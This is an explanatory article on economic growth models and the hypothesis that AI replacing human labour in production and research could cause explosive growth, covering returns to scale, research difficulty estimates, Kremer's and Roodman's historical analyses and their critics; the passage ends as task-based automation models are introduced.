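# Increasing returns and explosive growth when AI replaces scarce human labour in research

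## Inputs, returns to scale and what counts as explosive growth

The explosive growth hypothesis is the claim that AI able to do the work of people could make the world economy grow about ten times faster than it does now. Output per person in the most advanced economies has risen by roughly 2% a year since 1900, and neither electricity nor the computer changed that pace for long. The hypothesis's premise is that the supply of people limits growth. A country that produces more can invest in more machines, buildings and laboratories, but it cannot add people in the same way, and people still do much of the work, including most of the research that improves the machines. If AI could do that work, output could buy more of the input that now limits growth.

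The tools for answering this question come from growth theory, a branch of economics that long predates the current interest in AI. Davidson (2021) applied them at length in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

### The production function

A production function is an equation that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. The usual textbook form is

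Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers and other durable equipment), L is labour and A is the level of technology. A is something of a catch-all. Economists measure its growth as whatever growth in output remains after they have counted the growth of capital and labour, so it takes in better ways of organising work as well as inventions.

The exponents are elasticities, and an elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. If α, the capital share, is 0.3, 1% more capital raises output by 0.3%, and 1% more labour raises it by 0.7%. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses these values in a calculation for the United States. The next example uses them for an imaginary economy that starts with 100 machines and 100 workers.

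| Machines | Workers | Technology | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 1 | 123 |
| 400 | 100 | 1 | 152 |
| 200 | 200 | 1 | 200 |
| 200 | 200 | 2 | 400 |

Doubling the machines from 100 to 200, with the workforce fixed, adds 23 units of output. Doubling them again adds 29 but takes 200 more machines, so each new machine adds less than the ones before. Returns to capital diminish because the same number of workers has more machines to run.

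Returns to scale describe how output changes when several inputs rise together rather than just one. Doubling both machines and workers doubles output from 100 to 200, so capital and labour have constant returns to scale. If technology doubles as well, output quadruples. That is more than double, so the three inputs together have increasing returns to scale.

This form of the equation, known as Cobb–Douglas, assumes that inputs can replace each other fairly easily, since extra machines always add some output however few the workers. If inputs are harder to substitute, the scarce one becomes a binding input, or bottleneck, and the economy with 400 machines and 100 workers would produce much less than 152.

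### Ideas and the copying of factories

Economists justify the constant returns in the table with the replication argument. VoxEU's *New ideas about new ideas*, an account of the economist Paul Romer's work, illustrates it with a computer factory. A firm can double production by building the same factory across the street and filling it with equivalent workers and materials. It doesn't have to invent the computer again, because any number of factories can use the same design.

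Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1989) describes technology as a "nonrival, partially excludable good". A good is nonrival if any number of people can use it at once. Clancy and Besiroglu's *The Great Inflection?* gives the Python programming language and the chain rule in calculus as examples, and contrasts them with a building, which gets more crowded with each new occupant. "Partially excludable" means that an owner can use a patent or secrecy to exclude some users, but seldom all of them.

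Suppose firms paid for each unit of capital and labour what the last unit added to output. With the exponents above, 30% of output would go to the owners of capital and 70% to workers, leaving nothing for the people who came up with the technology. Romer therefore found that price-taking competition cannot hold in an economy with non-rival technology. His model instead has monopolistic competition, in which the owner of a design can charge more than it costs to make one more copy of the product, and the margin pays for the research.

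Clancy and Besiroglu explain why doubling an economy's capital and labour more than doubles its output. It doubles the number of factories, and it also doubles the people and equipment available for research. The resulting discoveries then raise productivity in every factory. How far output rises beyond double depends on how readily research effort turns into better technology.

### The ideas production function

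Growth models describe that conversion with an ideas production function, an equation that gives the rate of technical progress from research effort and the technology already reached:

dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1−β)

Here dA/dt is the amount by which technology improves per year and R is research effort, which may include laboratories and computing as well as researchers. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, and the roles of the two exponents are then easier to see:

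growth rate of A = R^λ / A^β

The parameter λ (parallel returns) is the percentage rise in the rate of progress when research effort at a given moment rises by 1%. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. Economists usually allow it to be lower, because people working at the same time duplicate one another's results. At a λ of 0.5, doubling the number of researchers speeds progress by 41%.

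Research difficulty, β, measures how fast further progress gets harder as technology advances. If β is zero, a fixed number of researchers improves technology by the same percentage every year. If β is positive, their percentage improvement shrinks each year, because each 1% improvement takes more work than the last. Davidson interprets the past 80 years as showing a positive β, since the number of researchers grew exponentially while income per person kept growing at the same steady rate.

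Papers use symbols differently, which makes them harder to compare. Erdil and Besiroglu use φ for research difficulty and β for the exponent on capital. In an older model by Charles Jones that Davidson discusses, φ stands for 1 − β.

The return to research, r = λ/β, is the long-run percentage gain in technology from 1% more research effort. If effort stays constant, the equation implies that A^β rises by β × R^λ every year. After a long time the starting level hardly matters, and A is close to (β × R^λ × t)^(1/β), where t is the number of years. Research effort has the exponent λ/β in that expression, so 1% more effort eventually leaves technology r% higher. For technology to improve at a constant rate, research effort has to grow at that rate divided by r.

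Erdil and Besiroglu take a value of about 0.32 for the whole US economy from work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. With that figure, 1% annual growth in technology requires research effort to grow by about 3% a year. In the doubling experiment, a country doubles its capital and labour and keeps the same fraction of each in research. Output doubles at once by replication. The doubled research effort also leads to additional discoveries, which build up slowly and in the long run raise technology by a factor of 2^0.32, or about 1.25, so output ends up 2.5 times as large as it would otherwise have been.

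This result is less certain than the algebra makes it look. The estimate of r comes from aggregate data, and Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that institutions such as property rights may be a more fundamental cause of growth than the number of people looking for ideas. The replication argument also assumes that land is available for the second factory.

### Which inputs output can buy

Suppose that land has an exponent of 0.1 and that capital and labour share the remaining 0.9. Doubling all three inputs would double output, but doubling only capital and labour multiplies it by 2^0.9, or about 1.87. A country with plenty of money but no spare land is limited to the smaller increase, at least until its technology improves. We therefore need to know both the exponent on each input and whether greater output leads to more of that input.

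The literature's usual name for an input of that kind is "accumulable". In Davidson's definition an input is accumulable if its stock grows faster when output is higher. Capital is the standard example:

dK/dt = s × Y − δ × K

Capital includes machines, factories, computer chips and research equipment. Each year people invest a fraction s of output in new capital, and a fraction δ of the existing stock wears out. More output leads to more investment and so more capital, which raises output further.

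Extra output does not increase the supply of land, and today it does not increase the supply of human labour either. The world's labour force can grow every year and still fail this test, as long as an extra trillion dollars of output would not make it larger still. Davidson dates the end of the link between extra output and extra people in rich countries to around 1880, when birth rates began to fall as incomes rose. Output can pay for schooling, which makes each worker more productive, but Davidson notes that this too has diminishing returns.

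An economy can accumulate technology in principle, because output can fund research, but research also needs researchers. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of Erdil and Besiroglu's paper, describes labour as probably the only key input that an economy cannot readily scale up as it grows, with the caveat that technology depends on labour. This judgement applies to present conditions, in which rich economies still have room to build and energy to draw on. A different input could later replace labour as the scarce one.

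Technology can change which inputs are accumulable. An AI system that could do a person's job would be capital, and a firm could buy more of it.

### Three meanings of "explosive"

Explosive growth usually means world output rising by more than 30% a year, whatever the shape of the curve, and Davidson uses this threshold. Erdil and Besiroglu also require output to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, which rules out a quick recovery from a disaster. Clancy and Besiroglu use a lower rate but require it to last, with growth of at least ten times the past century's annual average for at least ten years. For income per person, that means about 20% a year, enough to multiply income sixfold in a decade. At 2% a year, the same gain takes about 90 years.

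At 30% a year, output doubles every 2.6 years. The economist Benjamin Jones, who reviewed Davidson's report and thought such growth very unlikely, rounded this to 2.5 years and pointed out that people would be about 1,000 times richer after 25 years (exact compounding gives about 700). He added that American income per person today is only about 100 times the level at which people starve, so those 25 years would have to deliver ten times the gains of all human history. Measured in doublings, the gain would be about one and a half times everything achieved so far, since a thousandfold gain is ten doublings and a hundredfold gain is between six and seven, but it would still be unprecedented in 25 years.

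Hyperbolic growth is a statement about the shape of the curve. The growth rate keeps rising, and it rises so quickly that the equations reach infinity at a finite date. The simplest equation with this property is

dY/dt = s × Y^c, with c greater than 1

When c equals 1, the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential. When c is 1.5, every doubling of output raises the growth rate by 41%. An economy that starts at 3% a year then needs about 19.5 years for its first doubling, 13.8 for the second and 9.8 for the third. Each interval is 71% of the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into about 67 years. No real economy can do this, and Erdil and Besiroglu accept that resource limits must eventually stop output from growing arbitrarily large. The date at which the equation reaches infinity is best read as a date by which it must already have stopped describing the economy.

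An economy can meet one of these definitions without meeting the other. The example economy grows hyperbolically from its first day, but its growth rate does not pass 30% a year until year 60. An economy that grew at a constant 35% a year would be explosive by the 30% threshold, but its growth would be exponential, not hyperbolic. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) use "explosive" differently in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, where it means super-exponential growth, or any path on which the growth rate keeps increasing. This is broader than hyperbolic growth. For example, if the growth rate started at 1% and rose by one percentage point every year without end, growth would be super-exponential, but output would be finite on every date.

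The remaining sense is a temporary jump. Economists distinguish a growth effect, which changes the growth rate permanently or for a long time, from a level effect, which raises output once and then leaves the growth rate as it was. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that a large enough level effect can push growth past the 30% threshold while it lasts. If AI took over many tasks and raised output tenfold in eight years, growth would average 33% a year over that period, even without increasing returns. The same rise over 40 years would average about 6% a year. They consider this route less robust than those that work through a growing stock of AI workers, partly because it depends so heavily on the speed of the transition. In their own example of a slow transition, output rises 10,000-fold at an even pace over 80 years, or about 12% a year. That is roughly four times the current growth rate of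 world output, which is about 3%, but well below the 30% threshold.

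## Why growth accelerates when output can buy every scarce input

Growth fades, holds steady or speeds up depending on how strongly output feeds back into itself through investment. The equation for hyperbolic growth covers all of these cases if c can take any value:

dY/dt = k × Y^c

Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, k × Y^(c−1), where k is a constant. If c is below 1, output still grows without limit, but by a smaller percentage each year. Growth is exponential if c equals 1 and hyperbolic if c is above 1. The table shows three economies that start out growing at 3% a year.

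| Year | Growth rate, c = 0.7 | Growth rate, c = 1 | Growth rate, c = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 25 | 2.4% | 3.0% | 3.9% |
| 50 | 2.1% | 3.0% | 5.5% |
| 75 | 1.8% | 3.0% | 9.2% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 3.0% | 30.0% |

When c is above 1, the quantity Y^(1−c) shrinks by the same amount every year, and output is infinite once that quantity reaches zero. This happens after

T = 1 / ((c − 1) × initial growth rate)

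With c at 1.3 and initial growth of 3%, T is 1/(0.3 × 0.03), or about 111 years. The growth rate takes half that time to double. Over the first 25 years it rises by less than one percentage point, a change that booms and recessions could easily hide. A few decades of nearly constant growth are therefore weak evidence against hyperbolic growth.

The equation treats the feedback as instantaneous, but each turn of the loop takes time because someone has to build the factory or finish the experiment before anyone can use the result. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* focuses on this delay in the case of AI systems that improve AI. It concludes that super-exponential progress would probably end once the loop could get no shorter, which makes a true vertical asymptote somewhat less likely. Growth could still accelerate a great deal before then.

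### The threshold for acceleration

The value of c depends on the inputs. Suppose output comes from a single bundle of machines, X, with Y = X^d, and people invest a fixed fraction of output in more machines. Then c = 2 − 1/d, so growth accelerates if d is above 1, which is the case of increasing returns.

Technology complicates this, because research gets harder as it advances. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore analyse a model with two stocks:

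Y = A × K^d

K stands for all the rival inputs that output can buy, such as machines and buildings. The exponent d is the elasticity of output with respect to K. Technology, A, follows the ideas production function, and output funds research.

Suppose output rises by 1% for some outside reason, and people keep investing the same fractions of it. Capital eventually rises by 1%, which adds d% to output. Research effort also rises by 1%, which in the long run improves technology by r% and adds another r% to output. The original 1% has then led to a further (r + d)%, and people invest part of that too. If r + d is 0.5, the successive gains are 0.5%, 0.25%, 0.125% and so on, shrinking toward zero. If r + d is above 1, each gain is bigger than the one before.

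Growth rates lead to the same answer. For output to grow at a constant rate g without help from outside, capital would have to grow at g and technology at r × g. Output would then grow at (r + d) × g, which equals g only if r + d is exactly 1 or growth is zero. Erdil and Besiroglu prove that growth in this model is hyperbolic if

r + d > 1

and that it is not hyperbolic otherwise. Their proof uses a simple rule for dividing investment between the inputs. A better rule might exist, but they need only one that works, provided that markets don't fail badly enough to prevent it.

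The threshold contains r + d rather than the production function's returns to scale, 1 + d, because a country cannot buy technology directly as it buys machines. It can only pay for more research. Doubling both A and K multiplies output by 2^(1+d), which is more than double for any positive d. If that were enough to make growth accelerate, growth would already be accelerating everywhere.

The threshold also depends on technology multiplying output, so that better designs raise output even if the stock of machines stays the same. Erdil and Besiroglu also work out the opposite extreme, in which inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, so the input that is hardest to expand limits the growth of the whole economy. In that case, if capital has constant returns, growth accelerates only if r is above 0.5, a much stricter condition. They set this case aside because the usual estimate of r comes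 from a model in which ideas multiply output.

### Measuring how hard research gets

That estimate comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They calculate research productivity, the percentage improvement each researcher achieves, by dividing the growth rate of technology by the effective number of researchers. They count effective researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of skilled workers, so that higher salaries don't look like additional research.

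If λ is 1, research productivity in the ideas production function is proportional to 1/A^β, so β is the percentage fall in research productivity for each 1% improvement in technology. Bloom and colleagues find that research productivity in the US economy as a whole halves every 13 years, a fall of about 5.3% a year, while technology improves by about 1.7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a β of about 3.1, so r is 1/3.1, or about 0.32.

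The result for computer chips is very different. Keeping up the regular doubling of chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The number of researchers therefore doubled a little over four times while density doubled more than 20 times, which gives a β of about 0.2 and an r of about 5.

| | β | r | Extra research needed after technology doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
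| Whole US economy | 3.1 | 0.32 | about 8.6 times as much |
| Chip density | 0.2 | 5 | about 1.15 times as much |

The last column gives the research effort needed to sustain the same percentage rate of progress. Research productivity fell at broadly similar annual rates in the two cases, but chips improved far more. The r for chips does not belong in the threshold for the whole economy, because doubling chip density does not double what a country can produce with its existing workers and machines. A percentage gain in density therefore raises output much less than the same percentage gain in A.

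The true value of r could be higher or lower than 0.32. At 1.7% a year, technology takes about 40 years to double, so a series that starts in the 1930s contains only about two doublings. American productivity also benefits from foreign research and from improvements that no research budget records. Nobody has observed r at levels of technology far beyond today's. The two trends also determine only the ratio r, not λ and β separately. If λ is only 0.5, the same data imply a β of about 1.6 and the same r.

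### An economy with and without a limit on labour

This example uses a capital share of 0.4, which is slightly more favourable to acceleration than the 0.3 common in textbooks. If the number of workers is fixed and machines cannot replace them, capital is the only rival input that output can buy, so d is 0.4. Adding an r of 0.32 gives 0.72. An initial 1% gain in output then leads to further gains of 0.72%, 0.52%, 0.37% and so on. Including the original 1%, the gains total about 3.6%, so growth does not accelerate.

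Growth would fade away in this economy unless something from outside, such as an expanding labour force, sustained it. If the number of workers grows by 1% a year and labour has an exponent of 0.6, the added workers directly contribute 0.6 percentage points of growth. The feedback through capital and research multiplies this by about 3.6, so output grows by 2.1% a year. This balanced growth lasts only as long as the labour force keeps growing. Davidson thinks it about 75% likely that population growth ultimately explains the steady rise in income per person in recent times.

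Now suppose that machines can do everything workers do, in production and in research. Output can then buy both capital and labour, so d is 0.4 + 0.6 = 1, and r + d is 1.32. An initial 1% gain leads to further gains of 1.32%, 1.74% and 2.30%, and the gains keep getting larger. Research is just as difficult as before, with the same r of 0.32. The sum is higher only because output can now buy a replacement for labour, which adds labour's exponent of 0.6 to d. Automating only some tasks would have a more complicated effect.

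Growth can be hyperbolic even if d is below 1. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that, with r at 0.32, any d above 0.68 is enough. At 0.68, doubling every machine, building and AI worker would raise output by only 60%. A fixed input such as land could therefore have an exponent of up to 0.32 without stopping the acceleration, at least if other inputs can substitute for it as easily as the Cobb–Douglas form implies.

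### How quickly growth accelerates

A sum of 1.32 does not mean that c is 1.32. Erdil and Besiroglu describe c loosely as the returns to scale in their main text, but the derivation in their appendix gives a different expression for the two-stock model:

c = 1 + (r + d − 1) / (1/β + d)

With d at 1, λ at 1 and r at 0.32, c is about 1.24. Starting from 3% growth, output in the equation becomes infinite after about 138 years, compared with 104 years if c were 1.32. Growth accelerates more slowly than the sum suggests because capital and technology take time to respond to more investment, and research difficulty affects how long technology takes.

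The sum r + d therefore determines whether growth accelerates, while the pace also depends on β. If λ is 0.5 and r is still 0.32, c falls to about 1.20 and the date is 171 years away. The initial growth rate depends instead on k, and therefore on factors such as the price of a machine that can replace a worker. An economy that started at 10% a year with c at 1.24 would reach the same point in about 41 years.

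### The knife-edge objection

In *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), Samuel Hammond calls explosive growth "a trivial consequence of these knife-edge dynamics". A knife-edge is a condition that holds only if a parameter has one exact value. His example is the AK model, a standard model in which output is A × K, with A constant and an exponent of exactly 1 on capital. If the exponent is slightly lower, growth eventually fades, and if it is slightly higher, output goes to infinity. In Hammond's view, Davidson, like Erdil and Besiroglu, removes labour from the production function by assumption, and explosive growth then follows from the sensitivity of the equation.

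Steady growth is a knife-edge case in that model because it requires an exponent of exactly 1. Growth accelerates at any higher exponent. Davidson found the same problem, which economists call the linearity critique, throughout the literature on models that try to explain technical progress from within. He cites a 2007 proof by Jakub Growiec that a wide class of these models needs a knife-edge condition to produce constant exponential growth. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on the work of Bloom and colleagues, similarly argues that the convenience of exponential models is no reason to treat exponential growth as the default. It also argues that after 25 doublings of chip density, it is unsurprising that the next one takes many more researchers than the first.

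This reply removes the presumption in favour of steady growth, but it doesn't establish acceleration, because growth also fades whenever r + d is below 1. The dispute is then about the measured values of r and d. If d is 1, the sum exceeds the threshold of 1 by r.

Hammond's more serious argument is that r won't stay at 0.32. He expects it to trend towards zero without a major technological breakthrough. One of his two reasons is an analogy with Qatar, where an almost unlimited supply of migrant workers keeps the value of each additional worker low. But returns to labour diminish there because other inputs don't keep up, whereas the threshold concerns an economy in which machines, AI workers and research all expand together.

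Hammond's other reason is stronger. He cites the economist Thomas Philippon, who finds that technology grows by roughly constant amounts rather than constant percentages, with only one break in 130 years of American data, around 1930. If exponentially growing research effort produces only constant increments, r must fall as technology advances. With r close to zero, growth would accelerate only if d were at least 1, and even a small role for land would keep d below 1, so Hammond's knife-edge objection would be correct.

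Falling research productivity alone does not show that the acceleration would stop, because an r of 0.32 already allows for an 8.6-fold rise in the research needed each time technology doubles. If land had an exponent of 0.1, so that d was 0.9, r would have to fall below 0.1 to stop the acceleration. With λ at 1, that means a β above 10, so each doubling of technology would require at least 1,000 times as much research as the one before. The data for the whole economy cover only two doublings of technology and cannot rule this out, but the much longer record for chips gives no sign that such a collapse is inevitable.

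Some mechanism may also hold an economy on the knife-edge. Population growth does so in the economy with a sum of 0.72, but only until output can buy workers. Davidson discusses another mechanism, from a 2020 model by Pietro Peretto, in which new firms offset the increasing returns. As the economy expands, these firms enter and divide the research effort among more products, so each product improves no faster than before. In a simple version of the idea from the Foundation for American Innovation, a pizzeria may get better at making pizza as it grows, but people tire of pizza and switch to hamburgers, which need their own research.

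Davidson raises his expectation of exponential growth only slightly in response. Peretto's model requires the number of firms to grow faster than the population, which is hard to reconcile with the concentration in many industries. It also implies that a ban on new firms would send output to infinity at a finite date. Research productivity in chips fell within a single line of products, which is also hard to square with the model. Even if new products kept technology growing at a constant rate, AI that replaced labour could still raise growth considerably. With d at 1, output growth would keep rising, because each machine would become steadily more productive and its output would buy more machines. With d at 0.9 and technology improving by 1% a year, output growth would settle at 10% a year.

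## The historical case: when population grew with output

For most of human history, higher output led to more labour. Bigger harvests kept more children alive, and those children grew up to farm, build and sometimes invent. Labour was therefore an input that could accumulate, as machines can today. If the feedback between output and inputs works as the growth models imply, growth should have accelerated for as long as population rose with output.

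### The Malthusian loop

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, derived that acceleration from two assumptions. The first, from Thomas Malthus, is that population grows when income per person is above a subsistence level and shrinks when it is below. The second is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, regardless of population size. Since everyone can use an invention, a population twice as large improves its technology twice as fast.

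Output in the model depends on technology, population (P) and land (T). With Kremer's estimate of one-third for land's exponent, which he considers generous, the production function is

Y = A × P^(2/3) × T^(1/3)

Suppose a better plough raises A by 1%. Output also rises by 1%, so families have more than they need to subsist and more of their children survive. Land is fixed, so each 1% rise in population lowers income per person by a third of a percent. Population stops growing when income is back at subsistence, which takes 3% more people. The larger population produces ideas 3% faster, so the next improvement arrives sooner and population growth accelerates.

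If research never gets harder, the growth rate of population is proportional to population, which is the hyperbolic equation with c equal to 2. If research gets harder, the growth rate is proportional to P^(λ − β/3), so growth still accelerates if r exceeds one-third, the exponent on land. The modern American estimate of r, 0.32, would be slightly too low. Kremer also considers a version with capital, in which land's exponent might be only 0.1, so an r of 0.32 is more than enough.

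### Kremer's two tests

Kremer compared the model with estimates of world population going back a million years. These are some of them, with the average annual growth rate up to the next estimate in his series:

| Year | Population (millions) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.14% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% |
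| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% |

Across 37 periods, each additional billion people was associated with population growth about 0.52 percentage points faster. If technology had advanced at a pace unrelated to population, the relationship would have been flat. Technology might instead have accelerated on its own because existing inventions made new ones easier, but Kremer calculates that this would require a β of about −3, meaning that each doubling of technology would make progress eight times faster. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but progress did not speed up nearly that much.

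Many things have accelerated over the past 10,000 years, so a correlation between two rising series is limited evidence. Kremer's other test compares regions instead of dates. At the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC, melting ice caps raised sea levels, which flooded the land bridges between several regions and nearly ended contact between them. If these regions started with similar technology and population density, the largest had the most inventors and should have been the most technologically advanced when Europeans renewed contact around 1500.

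| Region | Land (million km²) | Population around 1500 (millions) | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.001–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 |

The regions' technology followed the same order. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers. Tasmanians lacked the mainland's boomerangs, spear-throwers and bone needles. The last inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island nearby died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer puts the probability of the other four regions falling into this order by chance at 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

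This is better evidence than the time series, because a worldwide trend cannot produce differences between isolated regions. But there are only five cases. A large landmass also has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which could have produced the same ranking even if population had no effect on invention. And when Kremer sets the model's one free parameter to match the Old World, the model predicts 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, less than a sixth of the actual figure.

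The test doesn't apply to countries in contact with one another. As Kremer points out, Belgium is rich because it can use technology from everywhere, and the size of its own population hardly matters.

### A statistical fit to world output

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, applied a similar idea to world output. He multiplied population estimates by estimates of income per person, most of them from the economic historian Angus Maddison, and fitted the equation

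growth rate of Y = s × Y^(c−1) + δ + random shocks

where s reflects how much people invest and δ allows for depreciation. The shocks are the main technical novelty. An epidemic that delays an invention by a century also delays everything that depends on the invention, so Roodman's method lets each shock feed into all later growth. Given one observation, the equation yields a probability distribution for the next, and he chose the parameters that make the actual sequence most likely.

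His preferred estimate of c, based on data from 10,000 BC to 2019, is 1.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling of output therefore raised the growth rate by about 46%. Most observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the predicted distributions. Projected forward, the equation reaches infinite output in a median year of 2047, and the probability that it never does is about 10^−69. Other choices of data move the median to between 2041 and 2060.

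That tiny probability assumes that the equation is correct, and recent decades are evidence against it. From 1960 onwards, each observation falls lower in its predicted range than the one before, because growth did not accelerate as much as the model predicts. By the formula for T, with c at 1.55, output would reach infinity 28 years after 2019 only if growth started at about 6.5% a year, roughly twice the actual rate. Starting at 3%, it would reach infinity around 2080. Roodman takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, not as a literal forecast for 2047.

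### The demographic transition and steady growth

Kremer's model gives a reason for the acceleration to end. People can raise only so many children, which limits population growth, but technology growth has no such limit while population keeps rising. Eventually technology improves too fast for population to keep up, and income per person rises above subsistence. Richer parents then tend to have fewer children. One explanation is that when wages are higher, parents give up more income for each hour they spend on childcare. Another is that better technology raises the value of schooling, so parents invest more in each child.

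Economists call this change the demographic transition. It began in rich countries in the late 19th century and reached most of the world later. By Roodman's figures, the average number of births per woman worldwide fell from about 5 in the early 1950s to 2.5 in the late 2010s. In 1960, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to 2,000 years of population data and projected that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Roodman writes in an essay for Open Philanthropy that population growth peaked at 2.1% a year eight years after their article and has since halved.

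Charles Jones's 1995 semi-endogenous model explains why growth could then become steady. "Semi-endogenous" means that technology comes from research, but its long-run growth rate depends on population growth, which the model takes as given. Doubling the number of researchers once speeds up progress for a while, but the effect fades as new ideas become harder to find. Permanent growth therefore requires the number of researchers to keep growing. If research effort grows at a constant rate, technology eventually grows at r times that rate.

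Population growth does not fully explain why income per person has grown so steadily. Roodman notes that US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at about 1.7%. Jones's model can accommodate this, because a larger share of people went into research and the number of researchers grew much faster than the population. But the rising share must then have roughly offset the slower population growth, and nothing in the model explains why it should. The share also cannot rise forever. With r at 0.32, research effort that grew by only 1% a year would improve technology by about 0.3% a year. Davidson therefore considers stagnation highly plausible unless AI changes this.

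### Poor data and a debatable curve

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) argues that the data are too poor to establish whether growth was already accelerating much in the run-up to the industrial revolution. He also doubts that an equation with a few fixed parameters could describe economies as varied as those of the past 10,000 years. He favours an alternative in which growth within each era was irregular and had a rough upper limit.

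The early figures are weak. In one historical database that Roodman uses, the uncertainty in world population is 25% for 1700, 75% for AD 1 and 100% for 10,000 BC. For most dates before 1500, nobody has estimated world income per person directly, so he fills the gaps by assuming that it rose and fell with population. As a result, income falls between 1300 and 1400 in his series, although historians think that European incomes rose after the Black Death.

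Even if we accept Kremer's figures, they are consistent with Garfinkel's reading. Population grew more than twice as fast in the five centuries after 1000 BC as in the two centuries after AD 1, when there were over three times as many people.

Defenders have good answers on measurement error but weaker ones on the shape of the curve. Kremer notes that random errors would tend to hide the relationship he found, because an estimate that is too low for one date makes growth up to the next date look too fast. Three other population datasets gave him similar results. Roodman scaled his earliest output figures up and down by a factor of about 2.7, with smaller adjustments for later dates, and the median year stayed between 2043 and 2050. No plausible error could hide the difference between prehistoric growth of less than 0.001% a year and modern growth of 1% or more. These checks show that growth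 accelerated over the whole period, but not that it did so smoothly.

In the discussion of Garfinkel's post, Roodman objected that Garfinkel mostly tests whether growth was proportional to output, which corresponds to c = 2. Rejecting c = 2 does not rule out hyperbolic growth, which only requires c to be greater than 1.

### Separate growth modes

Growth can also accelerate in steps. Hanson (1998), in *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, described two million years of world output with three modes: hunting, farming and industry. Each mode grows at a constant rate, about a hundred times faster than the previous one, and overall growth jumps when a new mode becomes large enough to affect the total.

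Suppose 99% of an economy grows by 0.1% a year and the remaining 1% by 4%. The whole economy grows by 0.14% at first. After about 118 years the two parts are equally large, and growth is about 2%, although neither part has accelerated. On this reading, a few rare transitions can raise the growth rate without any general feedback from output to growth.

Roodman accepts that growth may have been episodic and that all the episodes may be over. His model underestimates output in 1820, 1870 and 1913, as we would expect if industry was a separate mode. But he argues that separate modes don't make a future acceleration less likely. Hanson concluded, tentatively, that a new mode might appear within a century and double output in days. Two past transitions between modes are far too few, though, to predict the date or speed of a third. Hanson's output series is also weak because its creator, Brad De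 Long, inferred early incomes from population growth, using a relationship observed between about 1850 and 1950.

In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2022) extends his constant increments to the distant past. The increments are constant within each era but change in size from one era to the next, so this is another stepwise reading. Nobody has found a test that clearly distinguishes these curves in the ancient data. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, which defends the feedback account, claims only "a reasonable (though ambiguous) fit".

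### Institutions and the industrial take-off

The industrial revolution began in Britain, although by Kremer's figures China had 225 million people in 1750 and all of Europe had 140 million. The number of potential inventors therefore cannot explain why it began there. Economists who regard institutions as fundamental instead credit secure property rights and other rules that reward invention and investment.

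Kremer thinks institutions may be the main reason why research output differs between countries or over short periods, and he finds it plausible that research productivity per person rose around 1800. But he argues that good and bad institutions average out over thousands of years, provided that their quality does not depend on population.

That condition is doubtful. Larger and richer societies could afford universities, courts and printing, so institutions may have improved as output grew. Higher output would then have raised later growth through better institutions as well as through more people, and adding AI workers would not automatically improve institutions.

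### From people to AI systems

Davidson argues that feedback between people and ideas made growth accelerate before 1880, and that we should by default expect feedback between AI systems and ideas to do the same. The historical record supports feedback between people and ideas as one possible explanation for the acceleration, alongside new growth modes and better institutions. But we cannot learn from population data whether AI would restore this feedback, because that depends on whether AI systems can do everything that additional people did. Erdil and Besiroglu consider their argument for explosive growth persuasive even if this account of history is wrong, because it rests on modern estimates and the logic of replication.

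Those modern estimates also imply a slower acceleration than the historical one. Kremer obtained values for research difficulty by combining the population record with modern growth rates, and Roodman's fit implies another. In the notation used here, they compare with the estimate from Bloom and colleagues as follows:

| Estimate | Evidence | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kremer | Population history and modern growth | 0.6 | 2 |
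| Roodman | World output since 10,000 BC | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| Bloom and colleagues | US research and productivity since the 1930s | 3.1 | 0.32 |

Part of the gap comes from how research input is defined. Kremer attributes modern progress to population growth of 1% a year, whereas Bloom and colleagues count research effort, which grew several times faster. Research may also have become harder than it was for most of history. If AI made it possible to accumulate every input and r stayed at 0.32, each doubling of output would raise the growth rate by about 18%, compared with 46% in Roodman's fit.

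## What changes when machines can do human work

Machines took over weaving, ploughing and arithmetic but not everything else people do, and AI may also replace people in some kinds of work long before others. Growth models therefore need to cover the cases between an economy where machines can do no human work and one where they can do all of it. Economists model these cases by dividing production into tasks.

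### Production as a set of tasks

The economist Joseph Zeira proposed the basic model in 1998, and Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, applied it to AI. Output depends on many tasks, each with its own exponent:

Y = A × X₁^a₁ × X₂^a₂ × …

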